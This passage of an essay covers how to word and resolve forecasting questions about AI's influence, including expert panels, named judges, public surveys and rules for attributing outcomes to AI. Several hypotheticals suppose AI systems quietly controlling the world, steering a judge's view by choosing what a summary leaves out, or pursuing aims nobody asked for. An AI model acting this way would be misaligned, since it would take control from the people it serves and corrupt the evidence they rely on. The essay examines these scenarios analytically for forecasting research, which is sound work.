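The wording was clear enough to settle this without a vote. That wording may also have been what the institute wanted, if it aimed to learn when governments would start approving models before release. But anyone who read the panel's forecast as the chance of governments intervening would have been badly misled, because the median expert gave only a 25% chance of a restriction by 2028 and a major intervention came within days.

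The directive may have failed to match the question in two other ways. It was an export-control measure, whereas the question required safety grounds, and it applied to foreign nationals rather than to the whole public. The Forecasting Research Institute mentions only that the models had already been released, but a resolver might have had to consider these points if the directive had come a month before the release.

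Some forecasters on the panel had argued that governments usually regulate how people use a product rather than whether a company may publish it. They were right about the kind of action to expect, and under the narrow wording they scored better for expecting no early restriction on release. Broadening the question would have lost that information. A better option would have been to add a second question on when a government would first restrict access to any AI model, released or not. If the second question had resolved Yes while the first stayed open, readers would have learned what kind of intervention had happened.

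### When the government renames AI

A question can be clear when it opens and become ambiguous later. On September 29, 2026, an executive order directed US federal agencies to use the term "Super Intelligence" for all AI. The law firm Arnold & Porter notes in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) that the legal definition of AI stayed the same.

Suppose a question written in 2025 asked whether a US federal agency would announce before 2028 that it was using superintelligence. Its author would have meant AI far beyond human ability. Since the order, an agency that announces a new help-desk chatbot might satisfy the wording. The resolver would have to decide whether "Super Intelligence", written as two words, counts as "superintelligence", and a Yes on that basis would be a false positive.

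The renaming could also cause false negatives. A forecaster might track AI's role in government by counting federal documents that mention "artificial intelligence". As agencies adopt the new term, the count could fall towards zero while their use of AI grows.

Both problems have simple solutions. A question writer can define superintelligence by what a system can do, and state that later changes in official usage don't affect the question. If a question counts uses of a term, its rules can include both the old term and any official replacement. The renaming would not have affected a question that relies on the legal definition of AI, but a future law could change that definition, so the question should give the date of the version it uses.

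### Questions without a usable source

In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write questions from news articles and company forecasts. Other agents rejected drafts that seemed ambiguous, trivial or hard to resolve. About 14,000 drafts yielded 1,499 finished questions, all resolving by the end of 2025. An expert checked a random sample of 100 and judged that three needed to be annulled. Bosse and colleagues estimate from this sample that about 96% of the questions were verifiable and unambiguous.

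Bosse and colleagues compare their annulment rate of 3.9% with a historical rate of about 8% for Metaculus. The comparison is weak because they cite no source for the Metaculus figure, and the margin of error on their own estimate runs from 1.1% to 8.4%, so the true rates could be the same. The generated questions also covered less than three months, while many Metaculus questions run for years, and the agents kept only the questions that looked easy to resolve. In a separate check, forecasters rejected 12 of 149 generated questions (8.1%) as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. An ambiguous question can still resolve without trouble if events make the answer clear.

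A US government shutdown stopped data collection for one of the three annulled questions, and the permitted sources for the other two didn't publish the required figures. None of the three failed because of a disputed word. The sample is small, but it fits Mahrous' finding that the source matters a great deal. An author can prevent the problem of unpublished figures by finding last month's figure in the permitted source before publishing the question, and can reduce the damage from an interruption in data collection by naming a substitute source.

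AI questions have failed in the same way. In April 2026, Kalshi ran a market on the month's top AI model. Its rule set the ranking time at 10:00 a.m. on April 30 but didn't name a leaderboard. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) excluded this market because rankings can disagree on a given day and Kalshi was free to choose among them. A Kalshi spokesperson had told Barron's that the company writes contracts with "provisions for all possible event scenarios".

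Metaculus annulled a question about AI forecasters, *When will an AI program be better than humans* at making Metaculus forecasts, after 185 people had taken part. It gave no reason alongside the result. The title alone doesn't specify, for example, whether "humans" means average users or the best ones, or how many questions the AI program would have to forecast. A similar question on the site avoids much of this ambiguity by asking when language models will beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a benchmark that already scores both.

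Automated judges may rarely annul questions. Bosse and colleagues resolved their 1,499 questions using three agents based on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which on their own would have annulled none. Wen and colleagues found that the best model they tested agreed with UMA's final answer in 90% of 259 disputed markets. That shows models could replace UMA voters cheaply, but it doesn't show that either would resolve disputes correctly.

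### Disputes about what happened

Some resolutions are disputed even when the question uses only simple words. In March 2026, about $12 million on Polymarket depended on whether Donald Trump would talk to the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, that month. Two weeks into the Iran war, reporters asked Trump whether he had spoken to Xi about it, and he said, "I have." Chinese state media, which often report the two leaders' calls, never confirmed a conversation in March.

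According to Devor, a UMA voter with roughly 10% of the vote then announced a Yes, and the market's odds of a Yes rose to 96.5%. After Polymarket declared that there was no consensus of credible reporting, dozens of voters switched sides, and the market resolved No. Two of the people who voted No had bet on No.

The author could have avoided the argument by writing that either leader's word was enough. The market would then have resolved Yes, even if Trump was mistaken or was thinking of an earlier call. Under a rule like this, the question asks what a source will claim rather than what is true. That works well when the source is a statistical agency, but badly when it is a politician. If a minister boasts that an AI system wrote the budget and the ministry's staff deny it, accepting the minister's word would settle the question without establishing who wrote the budget.

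Better wording could therefore have prevented the arguments over the suit and the top AI model, and would protect a question from the government's new name for AI. The panel's question about model releases needed a companion question rather than clearer wording. But no definition could establish whether Trump had called Xi in March or whether Cardi B had sung. Those questions needed a judge who had no stake in the answer and could annul the question if the evidence was too thin. UMA's voters often have a stake, and Polymarket once refunded traders because it thought the voters had reached the wrong answer. Evidence about AI influence is likely to be incomplete and contested, so a question's author should name the judge, whether an administrator or a panel of experts, before anyone makes a forecast.

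## Resolving questions by expert panels, named judges and surveys

Instead of relying on a statistic to settle a question, its author can appoint a panel of experts, name a single judge or survey the public. Forecasters then predict what those people will think. This suits questions about influence, because influence comes in degrees and no single number tracks it closely.

Suppose that, under a question's rules, software counts as running a benefits office once staff overrule fewer than 3% of its recommendations. A panel could read the case files, talk to the staff and find out whether the low rate reflects good software or careless reviewing. It could also rule on events the question writer did not foresee, such as a reform that moves the decisions to a contractor. But forecasters would have to guess what standard the panelists will apply.

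### Two proposals for a resolution council

Panels take a lot of time. Seven panelists who each spent three hours on the evidence would use 21 hours, compared with Metaculus' usual limit of about 15 minutes. The AI Forecasting Resolution Council was an attempt to share that work. Its members were researchers who volunteered to rule on AI questions for any forecasting project that asked, and a group called Parallel Forecast managed the requests.

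The founders wanted the council for questions on which a strict reading gives a misleading answer. In their example, a forecaster in 2000 predicts that by 2020 an AI system will have become superhuman at the board game Othello purely by playing against itself. By 2020 the methods very probably existed, but nobody had bothered to build the system, so the forecast was technically wrong. Council members could instead judge whether somebody could have built it. They could also compare results on different benchmarks if researchers abandoned the original one.

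The list of AI questions that Open Philanthropy later commissioned uses the same idea. For example, it relies on a "resolution council" to estimate how much the Chinese government will have spent on training AI models by 2040, since the government probably won't disclose the figure. The writers also noted that a council could rule on how much extinction risk a very large training run creates, but its members might know no more about that than the forecasters do. A ruling is worth predicting only if the panelists will have evidence that forecasters lack today.

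It is unclear whether either council ever settled a forecast. Parallel Forecast launched its council as a trial, with a public database for rulings. Under the later list, users would have to find their own council. A question writer who relies on a future panel should therefore recruit the panelists and set aside money to pay them before the question opens.

AI can also influence panels. In the Delphi method, experts answer anonymously, see feedback on the group's answers, then answer again. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a recent version in which generative AI models help the group reach consensus. A panel ruling on AI influence should avoid this version, though it may save time on other subjects, because nobody could tell how much the models had shaped the ruling.

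### Nick Bostrom as the judge

Naming a single person as judge takes much less work. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 superforecasters and experts made forecasts about threats to humanity. One question was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Hadshar gives the median probabilities in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*

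| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| AI experts | 9% | 46% | 87% |

Naming Bostrom as the judge means the question writer doesn't need a long definition of AGI, and a single email to him might be enough to resolve the question. But forecasters then have to predict Bostrom's judgment as well as AI progress. One team listed "Nick Bostrom Convincing" among the possible obstacles to a Yes.

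In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave a 13% chance that AGI would exist by 2070, though they had given a 20.5% chance that Bostrom would affirm its existence by 2050. The survey used a demanding definition of AGI, under which cheap AI could fully replace human labour or would transform the economy just as much. The superforecasters may have expected Bostrom to accept something less, or they may have been inconsistent, as Hadshar suggests, but we can't tell which from their forecasts about him.

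Since 2022, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which Bostrom directed, has closed, and his professorship there ended in 2024, according to his *Curriculum Vitae*. He can still answer the question, but a question that named "the director of the Future of Humanity Institute" would no longer have a judge.

His attitude to AI may have changed too. In 2019 he called it a bigger threat to human existence than climate change. Futurism's *Philosopher's Groan* reports that he has since avoided repeating this when asked, and has said that completely reorganising society "could be a positive thing". A warmer attitude to AGI needn't change what he counts as AGI, but he could also adopt a new definition, so the question's author should ask the judge to publish a definition, with some examples, when the question opens.

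The 2100 version has a simpler problem, since Bostrom would be 127. He could supply a Yes only by giving it decades before the deadline, unless somebody else may answer for him. McCaslin and colleagues wrote substitutes into several of their questions:

- In MD30, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith has to be at least 90% confident that AI meeting his own definition of an advanced, strategically aware planner exists. If he is unavailable, a panel nominated by Open Philanthropy's 2022 researchers decides.
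- In HP27a, Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, judges progress in understanding how language models work. He may nominate a panel instead, which helps only if he is available to nominate one.
- In PV50, which runs to 2050, alignment experts can replace Olah with the most respected specialist in the field.

The last arrangement is the most durable because it depends on the field continuing to exist, and not on one person or employer.

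A named judge is also easier to influence than a panel. If Bostrom asked a chatbot to summarise the evidence on AGI, what the summary included could determine his answer, which would be a small example of agenda control. He could reduce this risk by writing down a provisional verdict before consulting any AI system. A developer could also hire the judge, so the question writer should require the judge to declare any paid work for AI developers and any shares in them.

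### Asking the public

A survey doesn't depend on any one judge. McCaslin and colleagues' question ZZ37 began with an expert's worry that AI might be "enthralling and directing" the actions of tens of thousands of people, as a cult does. The question resolves Yes if, by 2050, at least 2% of respondents in a representative US survey strongly agree both that they rely on an AI's advice for "nearly every important decision" they make and that they trust the AI they use most to know what is best for them.

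The second way to reach a Yes is through worries about a relative or close friend, but both statements for it are worded as questions, so nobody can strongly agree with them.

Two percent of American adults is more than five million people, about a hundred times the size of a cult of 50,000, which an ordinary poll would not detect. But 2% is also low enough for error to produce a Yes. In a poll of 1,000 people, 20 careless or joking respondents would be enough. Even without them, if the true share were 1.5%, about one such poll in eight would show 2% or more by chance. ZZ37 accepts any representative survey, and over ten polls the chance that at least one reached 2% would be above 70%. The author should name one large survey in advance and add a statement that nobody could honestly agree with, to identify careless respondents.

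ZZ37 cannot be resolved unless someone runs the survey, and it has no starting figure. By contrast, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) had a starting figure when it asked experts to forecast the share of adults who say they use AI every day for companionship or emotional support. The share was already 6%, and the median expert expected 15% by 2030. Surveying people on ZZ37's two statements now would provide a similar baseline.

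Public attitudes could also change what the answers mean. By 2045, people might find taking an AI system's advice as ordinary as following a satnav, and not think of it as reliance. The people an AI system influences most might be the least likely to notice. Software could also fill in online questionnaires, so researchers should interview at least some respondents in person.

MQ50 asks the public about something much harder to observe. It resolves Yes if more than 60% of people in the three largest economies in 2050 agree that one particular AI system, chosen by a panel of experts as the one they believe has the most control, controls the world more than the richest country's government does. It also resolves Yes if an AI system is a keyword in 30% of *New York Times* articles, which would measure fame.

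The criteria don't say whether to measure GDP at market exchange rates, which puts the United States first, or adjusted for local prices, which puts China first. They also don't say whether to combine the three countries' results. If the countries were the United States, China and Germany, and the survey weighted people equally, China would get about three-quarters of the weight. Agreement from 80% of Chinese respondents could then produce a Yes even if nobody else agreed. Requiring 60% agreement in each country would prevent that.

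More fundamentally, most people have no way of knowing who controls the world. An alarming documentary could produce a Yes, and people might not notice an AI system that worked quietly through ministries. If a system did have more control than the American government, it might also control what people read about it, so a No would be least reliable in the situation MQ50 was meant to detect. ZZ37 is the better question because respondents at least report on their own lives.

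### Predicting what other people will say

All these questions use intersubjective resolution, in which forecasters predict what other people will say and their scores depend on what those people actually say. A forecaster in 2026 might predict how a panel will describe the state of AI in 2030. The panel votes that year, after seeing what happened, and its vote resolves the question.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argue for measures of this kind where objective scoring is impossible or would take too long. The XPT used a version called reciprocal scoring for its long-range questions. Forecasters gave their own probabilities and also predicted what the superforecasters and experts would say, and the organisers could score those predictions straight away.

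There is some evidence that paying people to predict superforecasters' answers encourages them to think carefully. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes an experiment that randomly divided participants into three groups. One group earned money for accuracy, one earned money for predicting superforecasters' answers, and one gave its opinion. Those predicting superforecasters were significantly more accurate than those giving an opinion. They were slightly less accurate than those paid for accuracy, though that difference could be due to chance, and they spent as much time on the questions and consulted as many sources.

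The method works less well if the people being predicted all make the same mistake. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters in the XPT gave AI only a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Somebody paid in 2022 to predict the superforecasters' answer would have done best by repeating their mistake. A panel that votes after the event can avoid such errors if the event leaves evidence it can examine.

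Skill at predicting other people's views is weak evidence of being right. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that, among superforecasters in the XPT, the fifth who best predicted other participants' views put the risk of human extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, while the worst fifth put it at 7%. The best predictors may have understood their opponents' arguments better, but people who hold a common opinion can also predict it by assuming that others agree with them.

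### How a share of votes became a probability

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys the same experts repeatedly, which may help separate real changes of mind from noise. Its questions can still be badly worded, and one in its first report, published on November 10, 2025, caused a dispute.

Participants read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and completes years of research in days or weeks. Participants then predicted what percentage of LEAP panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that each description best matched reality. The experts' average answer for "rapid" was 23%. Murphy and colleagues reported this predicted share as a 23% chance that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario.

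Yarrow Bouchard, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may give her a 90% chance of winning. The pseudonymous writer titotal worked through the consequences in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

Suppose an expert puts the chance of rapid progress at 23%. She thinks there is a 90% chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice if rapid progress happens, and a 20% chance if it doesn't. Her probability that the panel will choose "rapid" is 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%. Reporting that figure as her probability of rapid progress would overstate it by more than half. The survey asked for a third quantity, the percentage of panelists who would choose "rapid".

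The researchers replied that a question about the panel's future vote can be scored, while people may never agree on whether progress was "rapid". One of them initially defended reporting the answers as probabilities on this basis, which is known as intersubjective resolution. Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the report, added that a stubborn expert might call progress rapid whatever happened but could still usefully predict what his colleagues would say. He also argued that the error had little effect on the report's five main findings, each of which rested on several pieces of evidence.

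These are good reasons to ask about a panel's vote, but the predicted share is still not a probability. By early December 2025 the team had corrected the report, which now states that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. That wording matches the question, but nobody knows how many participants answered the question as written. The scenarios took up three and a half pages, with no reminder at the end of what to predict, and one superforecaster admitted misreading the question.

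Bouchard also thought that even the slow scenario was too ambitious, because it included household robots that could make coffee and unload a dishwasher. One of the researchers replied that some participants thought AI had already reached that scenario. Panelists who disagree this much about the present may disagree about 2030 even after seeing the same evidence. A panel on AI influence should therefore judge a current case first, so that forecasters can see how its members apply the terms.

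The panel may also change. The institute planned its monthly surveys to run through 2028, so somebody will have to bring the panelists back at the end of 2030. If sceptics are less willing to return than other panelists, the share choosing "rapid" will rise for reasons unrelated to AI.

### A forecaster who expects a leap or nothing

Another of the critics' examples shows why a single vote share can't express some beliefs. A forecaster sees a 51% chance of a leap in AI so obvious that every panelist will choose "rapid", and a 49% chance of no meaningful progress, in which case no panelist will. She is certain the share will be either 100% or 0%, but she can enter only one number in the survey.

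Her best answer depends on the scoring rule. Under absolute error, the penalty is the distance between her answer and the result. Answering 100% gives an expected penalty of 49, slightly lower than the 49.98 from answering 51%. Under squared error, which titotal reports that LEAP used, the penalty is the square of that distance. Answering 51% gives an expected penalty of 2,499, compared with 4,900 for answering 100%. Her best answer under squared error is therefore 51%, even though she considers that result impossible.

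That answer equals her probability of a leap only because she expects the panel to be unanimous and correct. Another forecaster who is certain that progress will be ambiguous and that 51% of panelists will choose "rapid" would give the same answer. Asking for probabilities would show that the two expect different futures.

| Forecaster | Predicted share choosing "rapid" | Chance that more than half choose it | Chance that more than 90% choose it |
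|---|---|---|---|
| Expects a leap or nothing | 51% | 51% | 51% |
| Expects a divided panel | 51% | 100% | 0% |

The first forecaster could express her belief by answering "What is the probability that more than 90% of panelists will choose 'rapid' at the end of 2030?" and the same question for fewer than 10%. She would answer 51% and 49%. titotal also recommends asking people directly for the probability of rapid progress. Nobody can score that answer objectively, but comparing it with their forecast of the panel's choice would show how far they trust the panel.

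A question about AI influence can take the same form. Seven named panelists would judge whether software, not officials, now chooses most winning bids at a ministry. Forecasters would give the probability that at least five will agree that it does, rather than predict how many will.

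## Attributing influence to the AI system, its maker or its user

Attribution means deciding whether an outcome is due to an AI system, its maker, its user or something else. A panel judging whether software chooses a ministry's winning bids needs a rule for this. Most questions about AI influence depend on attribution, but few state what kind of causal link they require.

### Four claims about one rule

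Suppose an agriculture minister has to decide which farms get drought relief. Her staff ask an AI model for a draft rule, and the draft limits relief to farms of at least 20 hectares. She signs it, and thousands of small farms that received payments in the last drought get none in this one. Someone who says that AI influenced this rule could mean any of four things.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
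| AI took part in the decision | A usage log, a contract or an official's statement |
| The minister followed the AI's output unchanged | The model's draft and the published rule |
| The rule would have been different without AI | An estimate of what the ministry would have done otherwise |
| The rule served an aim that no human had | A consistent tendency in the model, plus the instructions that the staff and the developer gave it |

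Participation is the easiest to show but is weak evidence of influence. For example, McCaslin and colleagues' question HB30, on AI in nuclear weapons, can resolve Yes if an official of a nuclear power says the country has put AI into its weapons control system or launch protocol, or plans to. The official doesn't have to say what the AI does there.

To check whether a minister followed an AI system's draft unchanged, an observer should compare the decisions in the draft and the final text rather than the wording. If lawyers reword every sentence but keep a 20-hectare limit, the decision hasn't changed. But if staff told the AI system to write in that limit, a perfect match shows only that the system followed instructions.

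Whether AI made a difference depends on what would have happened without it. An old staff memo recommending a 5-hectare limit would be good evidence of that, but the minister might have raised the limit to 20 anyway. A ministry that writes many rules could get better evidence by choosing half of them at random for staff to draft without the model. If the AI-assisted rules excluded 12% of applicants on average and the others excluded 8%, the model would be making a difference, although nobody could tell which rules it had changed. This test would also detect some agenda control, where the model leaves out an option that the minister would have preferred.

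The claim that the model aimed to exclude small farms is the hardest to establish. An investigator would have to rule out that the minister, her staff or the developer wanted to exclude them, and that the model made a simple mistake. Testers could give the model the same task many times with different facts about the drought. If it excluded small farms in nearly every draft, whatever the facts, a simple mistake would be unlikely.

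People could still debate whether that tendency was an aim, because the model might have learned it from decades of farm policy written by people who did favour large farms. A clairvoyant couldn't identify an aim, any more than a goal, by watching a system's behaviour. Question writers could instead ask whether testers found a consistent tendency that nobody had asked for.

### How real questions word the causal link

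In its questions about AI catastrophes, the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament counted a catastrophe if it would not have happened "but for" AI's involvement in the year before. The one-year window excludes remote causes. Without it, a war in 2060 might count because a general had used a chatbot to pass his exams in 2025. But the window can also exclude causes that matter. If a ministry's AI model drafted a drought rule 14 months before the first farm lost its payment under that rule, the loss would not count.

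McCaslin and colleagues have a similar test without a window in HS40, a question about repeated harms by large companies. A panel of experts has to conclude that the damage would not have occurred without the AI systems the company used. Their other questions use different tests:

- EX50 asks whether an AI system "autonomously" performs 90% of the responsibilities of a top executive role, according to at least three current or former executives at S&P 500 companies. It doesn't define the word. (EX50 can also resolve Yes through a rise in research productivity.)
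- CX50, the question about a million deaths, requires a panel to find that the deaths were not the intention of any human with "at least nominal control" over the AI's relevant decisions.
- ZD40, a question about accidental damage, requires that neither the groups that designed the AI nor those that deployed it intended the harm.

These questions are about deaths, damage and executive work, but their tests can also apply to the drought rule. The table is based on the assumptions that the staff would have proposed 5 hectares without the model, that the rule took effect within a year of the draft, and that the minister signed it herself.

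| Test | Nobody wanted to exclude small farms | The minister wanted to, and would have done it anyway | The developer tuned the model to favour large farms |
|---|---|---|---|
| But for AI's involvement within a year | Yes | No | Yes |
| AI acted autonomously | No | No | No |
| No human in nominal control intended it (CX50) | Yes | No | Yes, if only the minister counts as in control |
| Neither designers nor deployers intended it (ZD40) | Yes | No | No |

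A question that uses the word "autonomously" resolves No in every column because a human signed the rule. It would probably still resolve No if the minister signed everything the model drafted without reading it, which is close to what people fear. The word works for purchases that software completes by itself, but not for government decisions, which a person usually has to sign.

A question should specify whose intentions matter, as the developer's case shows. ZD40 does this better than CX50 because it names designers as well as deployers. CX50's panel could disagree about whether a developer who shaped the model but never saw the ministry's request had nominal control over the model's draft.

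None of the tests distinguishes an AI system's aim from an accident. In the first column, the answers would be the same whether the model had a stable preference for large farms or had misread a table. CX50's finding about intention rules out deliberate misuse, but it doesn't show that the AI had an aim. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about outcomes over the next thousand years, participants gave separate probabilities for AI causing extinction intentionally, unintentionally and through misuse.

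*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) takes a similar approach with AI models as the forecasters. It asks them for the probability that "future AI advances" will cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment, then asks them to choose the most likely primary cause from malicious use, an AI race, organizational risks and rogue AI. A question about the drought rule could offer the minister, the developer, the model and "cannot be determined" as answers. Without the last option, a panel would have to choose one of the other three even when the evidence was missing.

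### When a human has reviewed the output

Question writers often hesitate to blame AI once a person has approved its work. In *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*, a market on the prediction site Manifold, an incident counts only if it is a direct consequence of an AI's decisions, actions or output and would not have happened without AI. An ordinary software bug doesn't count. Each death counts as $10 million of damage, so 100 deaths would be enough.

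In the comments on *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*, one commenter suggested that the CrowdStrike bug might already qualify if ChatGPT or something similar had written it. The question's creator replied that they would hesitate to attribute the problem fully to AI if a human had reviewed, edited and submitted the code. The creator also said that a disaster would count if a human told an AI to cause it without specifying any details, but not if the human used the AI as a "research assistant".

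The creator is therefore considering who had overall control and whether the incident would have happened without AI. By that standard, the drought rule probably wouldn't count, because the minister reviewed and signed it. Disputed borderline cases resolve as N/A, so forecasters could lose their scores on the kind of case that matters most for influence in government.

*AI safety activist causes significant AI catastrophe to slow capabilities development?* is broader. It counts misuse, provided that AI is a necessary cause and not "merely incidental or background". Counting misuse makes sense in a question about harm from AI, but in a question about AI gaining influence, it would treat a criminal's use of a model as the model's own power.

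It also becomes harder to imagine what would have happened without AI as people rely on it more. If the ministry no longer employs anyone who can draft a rule, there would be no rule without the model, so everything the model drafted would pass a "but for" test. If three companies' models would all have proposed 20 hectares, replacing one with another would not change the proposal, so no single model would pass. The question writer has to specify whether the comparison is with the same staff without AI, the staff the ministry used to have, or a different model.

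Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel disagreed about a similar problem. Some thought AI was becoming so entangled with every route to a global catastrophe that it was hard to imagine a catastrophe without AI. Others thought the non-AI routes were substantial risks by themselves. The median expert attributed about 67% of the century's total catastrophic risk to AI if AI progressed rapidly, and roughly 30% if it progressed slowly. Part of that difference could come from what forecasters count as an AI-related catastrophe rather than from how dangerous they think AI is.

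### Youth employment as an economic test

Economists can't rerun the past few years without AI, so they compare workers who are more exposed to it with workers who are less exposed. An occupation is exposed if AI can do many of its tasks. Three studies from 2026 made different comparisons and reached different conclusions.

| Study | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | Workers aged 22–25 in the most exposed jobs with their peers | Employment was 19% lower in the exposed group |
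| Banque de France | Permanent hiring of young people in more and less exposed occupations since late 2022 | Hiring fell more in exposed occupations, with no discernible fall in total headcount |
| Statistics Canada | Youth hiring in jobs with high and low exposure | Hiring also fell where exposure was low, and there was no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring |

The Stanford result is from *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026). The French result is from the Banque de France's *Generative AI* (October 2026). Head Topics reported the Canadian result in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026).

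Suppose employers used to hire 100 young people a year in jobs exposed to AI and 100 in other jobs, and now hire 70 and 80. A weak economy could explain a 20% fall in both groups, and the further ten-point fall in the exposed jobs might be due to AI. If hiring had fallen to 70 in both groups, there would be no difference to attribute to AI. Canada's results are closer to that second case.

The extra fall might still have another cause. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, and software companies had hired heavily during the pandemic. Programming is one of the occupations most exposed to AI, so a slump in the software industry could look like an effect of AI.

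The comparison can also understate AI's effect. If a company expects AI to take over its office work and freezes all hiring, it will stop recruiting drivers too. Hiring would then fall in the less exposed group because of AI, which would narrow the gap between the groups.

A gap in employment doesn't necessarily mean anyone lost a job. If employment in exposed jobs stayed at 100 while employment elsewhere grew from 100 to 123, the exposed group would be 19% behind. The French result could also occur with few job losses, because employers can hire fewer young people while keeping their existing staff.

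The three studies contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest, because they cover different countries and the Stanford study measures how many people have jobs while the other two measure hiring. The American and French results are better evidence of an AI effect than a fall in youth employment alone would be. The Canadian result is a good reason not to assume the same effect everywhere.

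A question on whether AI will reduce youth employment leaves the resolver to choose what to compare. A better question would name the age group, the measure of AI exposure, the comparison group and the study. For example, it could ask whether the Stanford team's next update will report a gap above 25% between the specified groups. Even then, a Yes would show at most that AI had affected young people's jobs. It would not show that the AI systems themselves had gained influence, since managers still decided whom to hire and may have got exactly what they wanted from the software.

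### Democratic decline with and without AI

HS30b, another question from McCaslin and colleagues, began with an expert's worry that powerful AI systems might be "wrecking" institutions such as democracies while people responded inadequately or didn't care. The finished question resolves Yes if two things are true by 2030. The first is that one AI system passes a test of general knowledge, explores the first level of the video game Montezuma's Revenge quickly enough, and earns at least $100 million (or provides similar value). The second is that at least one of five kinds of decline has occurred:

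- A net 2 million people have moved from democratic to autocratic rule, according to the V-Dem Institute, which rates countries' political systems.
- The share of Americans who say they have friends or relatives to count on is 15 percentage points lower than in 2023.
- Trust in the police, the political system or the legal system has fallen 30% from its 2022 level in the EU countries that belong to the OECD.
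- Riots and violence against civilians have reached twice their 2022 level worldwide.
- Experts judge that at least half the recent articles from each of the three most-read online news sources contain false or misleading information.

The criteria don't require AI to have caused the decline. If the army overthrew an elected government in a country of 3 million people, the second part could be met even if AI played no role. Two million people is about 0.025% of the world's population, and the question gives no starting year for counting them. Requiring a net movement can also produce a false negative. If AI helped to destroy democracy in that country while an unrelated country of 5 million became democratic, there would be no net decline.

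Large political changes already have explanations other than AI. The V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) has a chapter on the decline of democracy in the United States. One section covers "executive aggrandizement", the growth of the executive's power at the expense of other institutions, which a president can pursue with or without AI.

In *Tearing at the Seams?*, von Knebel (2026) argues that modern democracy depends on an unusual set of conditions that may not last, and considers how automation could weaken it. Kulveit and colleagues similarly argue that states need people less as machines replace them. These arguments give a reason to expect AI to contribute to a rise in authoritarian states, but they don't help a resolver decide whether AI caused a particular coup.

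The Forecasting Research Institute's panel asked how many of the world's ten largest economies would be authoritarian under scenarios of slow and rapid AI progress. Forecasters didn't have to explain any particular collapse. If they expected more authoritarian states in the rapid scenario, the difference would show how much extra risk they associated with faster progress.

The institute's published highlights don't include the figures needed for that subtraction. Without any assumption about AI progress, the median expert expected the number to stay at about two through 2040. For rapid progress, the highlights give only probabilities, about 25% for four or more and 5% for five or more. Someone who sees a 25% chance of four or more can still consider two the most likely number. Rapid progress would add five percentage points if the chance of four or more was 20% with slow progress, but 20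 points if it was 5%.

Even with both figures, AI might not have caused the difference between them. A military race between the United States and China could speed up AI and also give governments an excuse to suspend elections. Authoritarian states would then be more common in scenarios with rapid AI progress even if AI did nothing to create them. We also can't use the panel's forecasts to determine afterwards what AI did, because only one scenario will happen.

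The count relies on the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index. The index scores 167 countries out of 10 and classes those below four as authoritarian, those from four to six as hybrid regimes and those above six as democracies (The Common Sense, *Global Democracy Slide Pauses in 2025*, 2026). Each of the eight large democracies on the list would have to lose more than two points to become authoritarian. Democracy Without Borders reports that seven countries changed category in 2025. Five became more democratic, Moldova became a hybrid regime, and Angola became authoritarian. No democracy became authoritarian that year, so it would be a big change if two of the largest did so by 2040.

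The choice of index matters too. The EIU's *Democracy Index 2025* (2026) describes a stabilisation after eight years of decline, with the United States as a glaring exception. The V-Dem report for the same year has a section headed "Democratic Gains Since 1978 Eradicated". A forecast about the direction of democracy could be right according to one source and wrong according to the other, even if the question didn't ask what AI contributed. The number of authoritarian economies could also change if a country dropped out of the top ten, unless the question fixed the list in advance.

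### Company power and AI power

*The AI Power Disparity Index*, by Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, proposes an index that would track the power of the groups that shape AI, such as technology companies, rather than the power of the algorithms themselves. It starts from the political scientist Robert Dahl's 1957 definition, under which A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. This is close to the claim that the drought rule would have been different without AI, except that in the index A is a company or some other group of people, not an AI system.

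The index would combine several dimensions of power:

- the resources an actor has (its bases)
- the ways it can use them to influence others (means)
- the kinds of behaviour it can affect (scope)
- how likely it is to succeed (degree)

So far the index is a framework without scores. Kim and colleagues recommend that experts from companies, universities and civil society choose the indicators through repeated rounds of surveys and interviews. Forecasters could use the index once it has published scores, but a rise would show that companies or other groups had gained power, not whether any AI system had.

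Political spending is among the easier things to count. MIT Technology Review reported in January 2025 that OpenAI had spent $1.76 million on lobbying the US government in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023. Campaign sums are larger. In August 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that a network of political groups called Leading the Future was starting with more than $100 million from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic announced it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards.

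A question about company spending should specify whether executives' donations count, because Brockman's own money is not OpenAI's. Leading the Future and Public First Action want different laws, so a single total for the AI industry would rise with every donation on either side, even if the two sides blocked each other completely.

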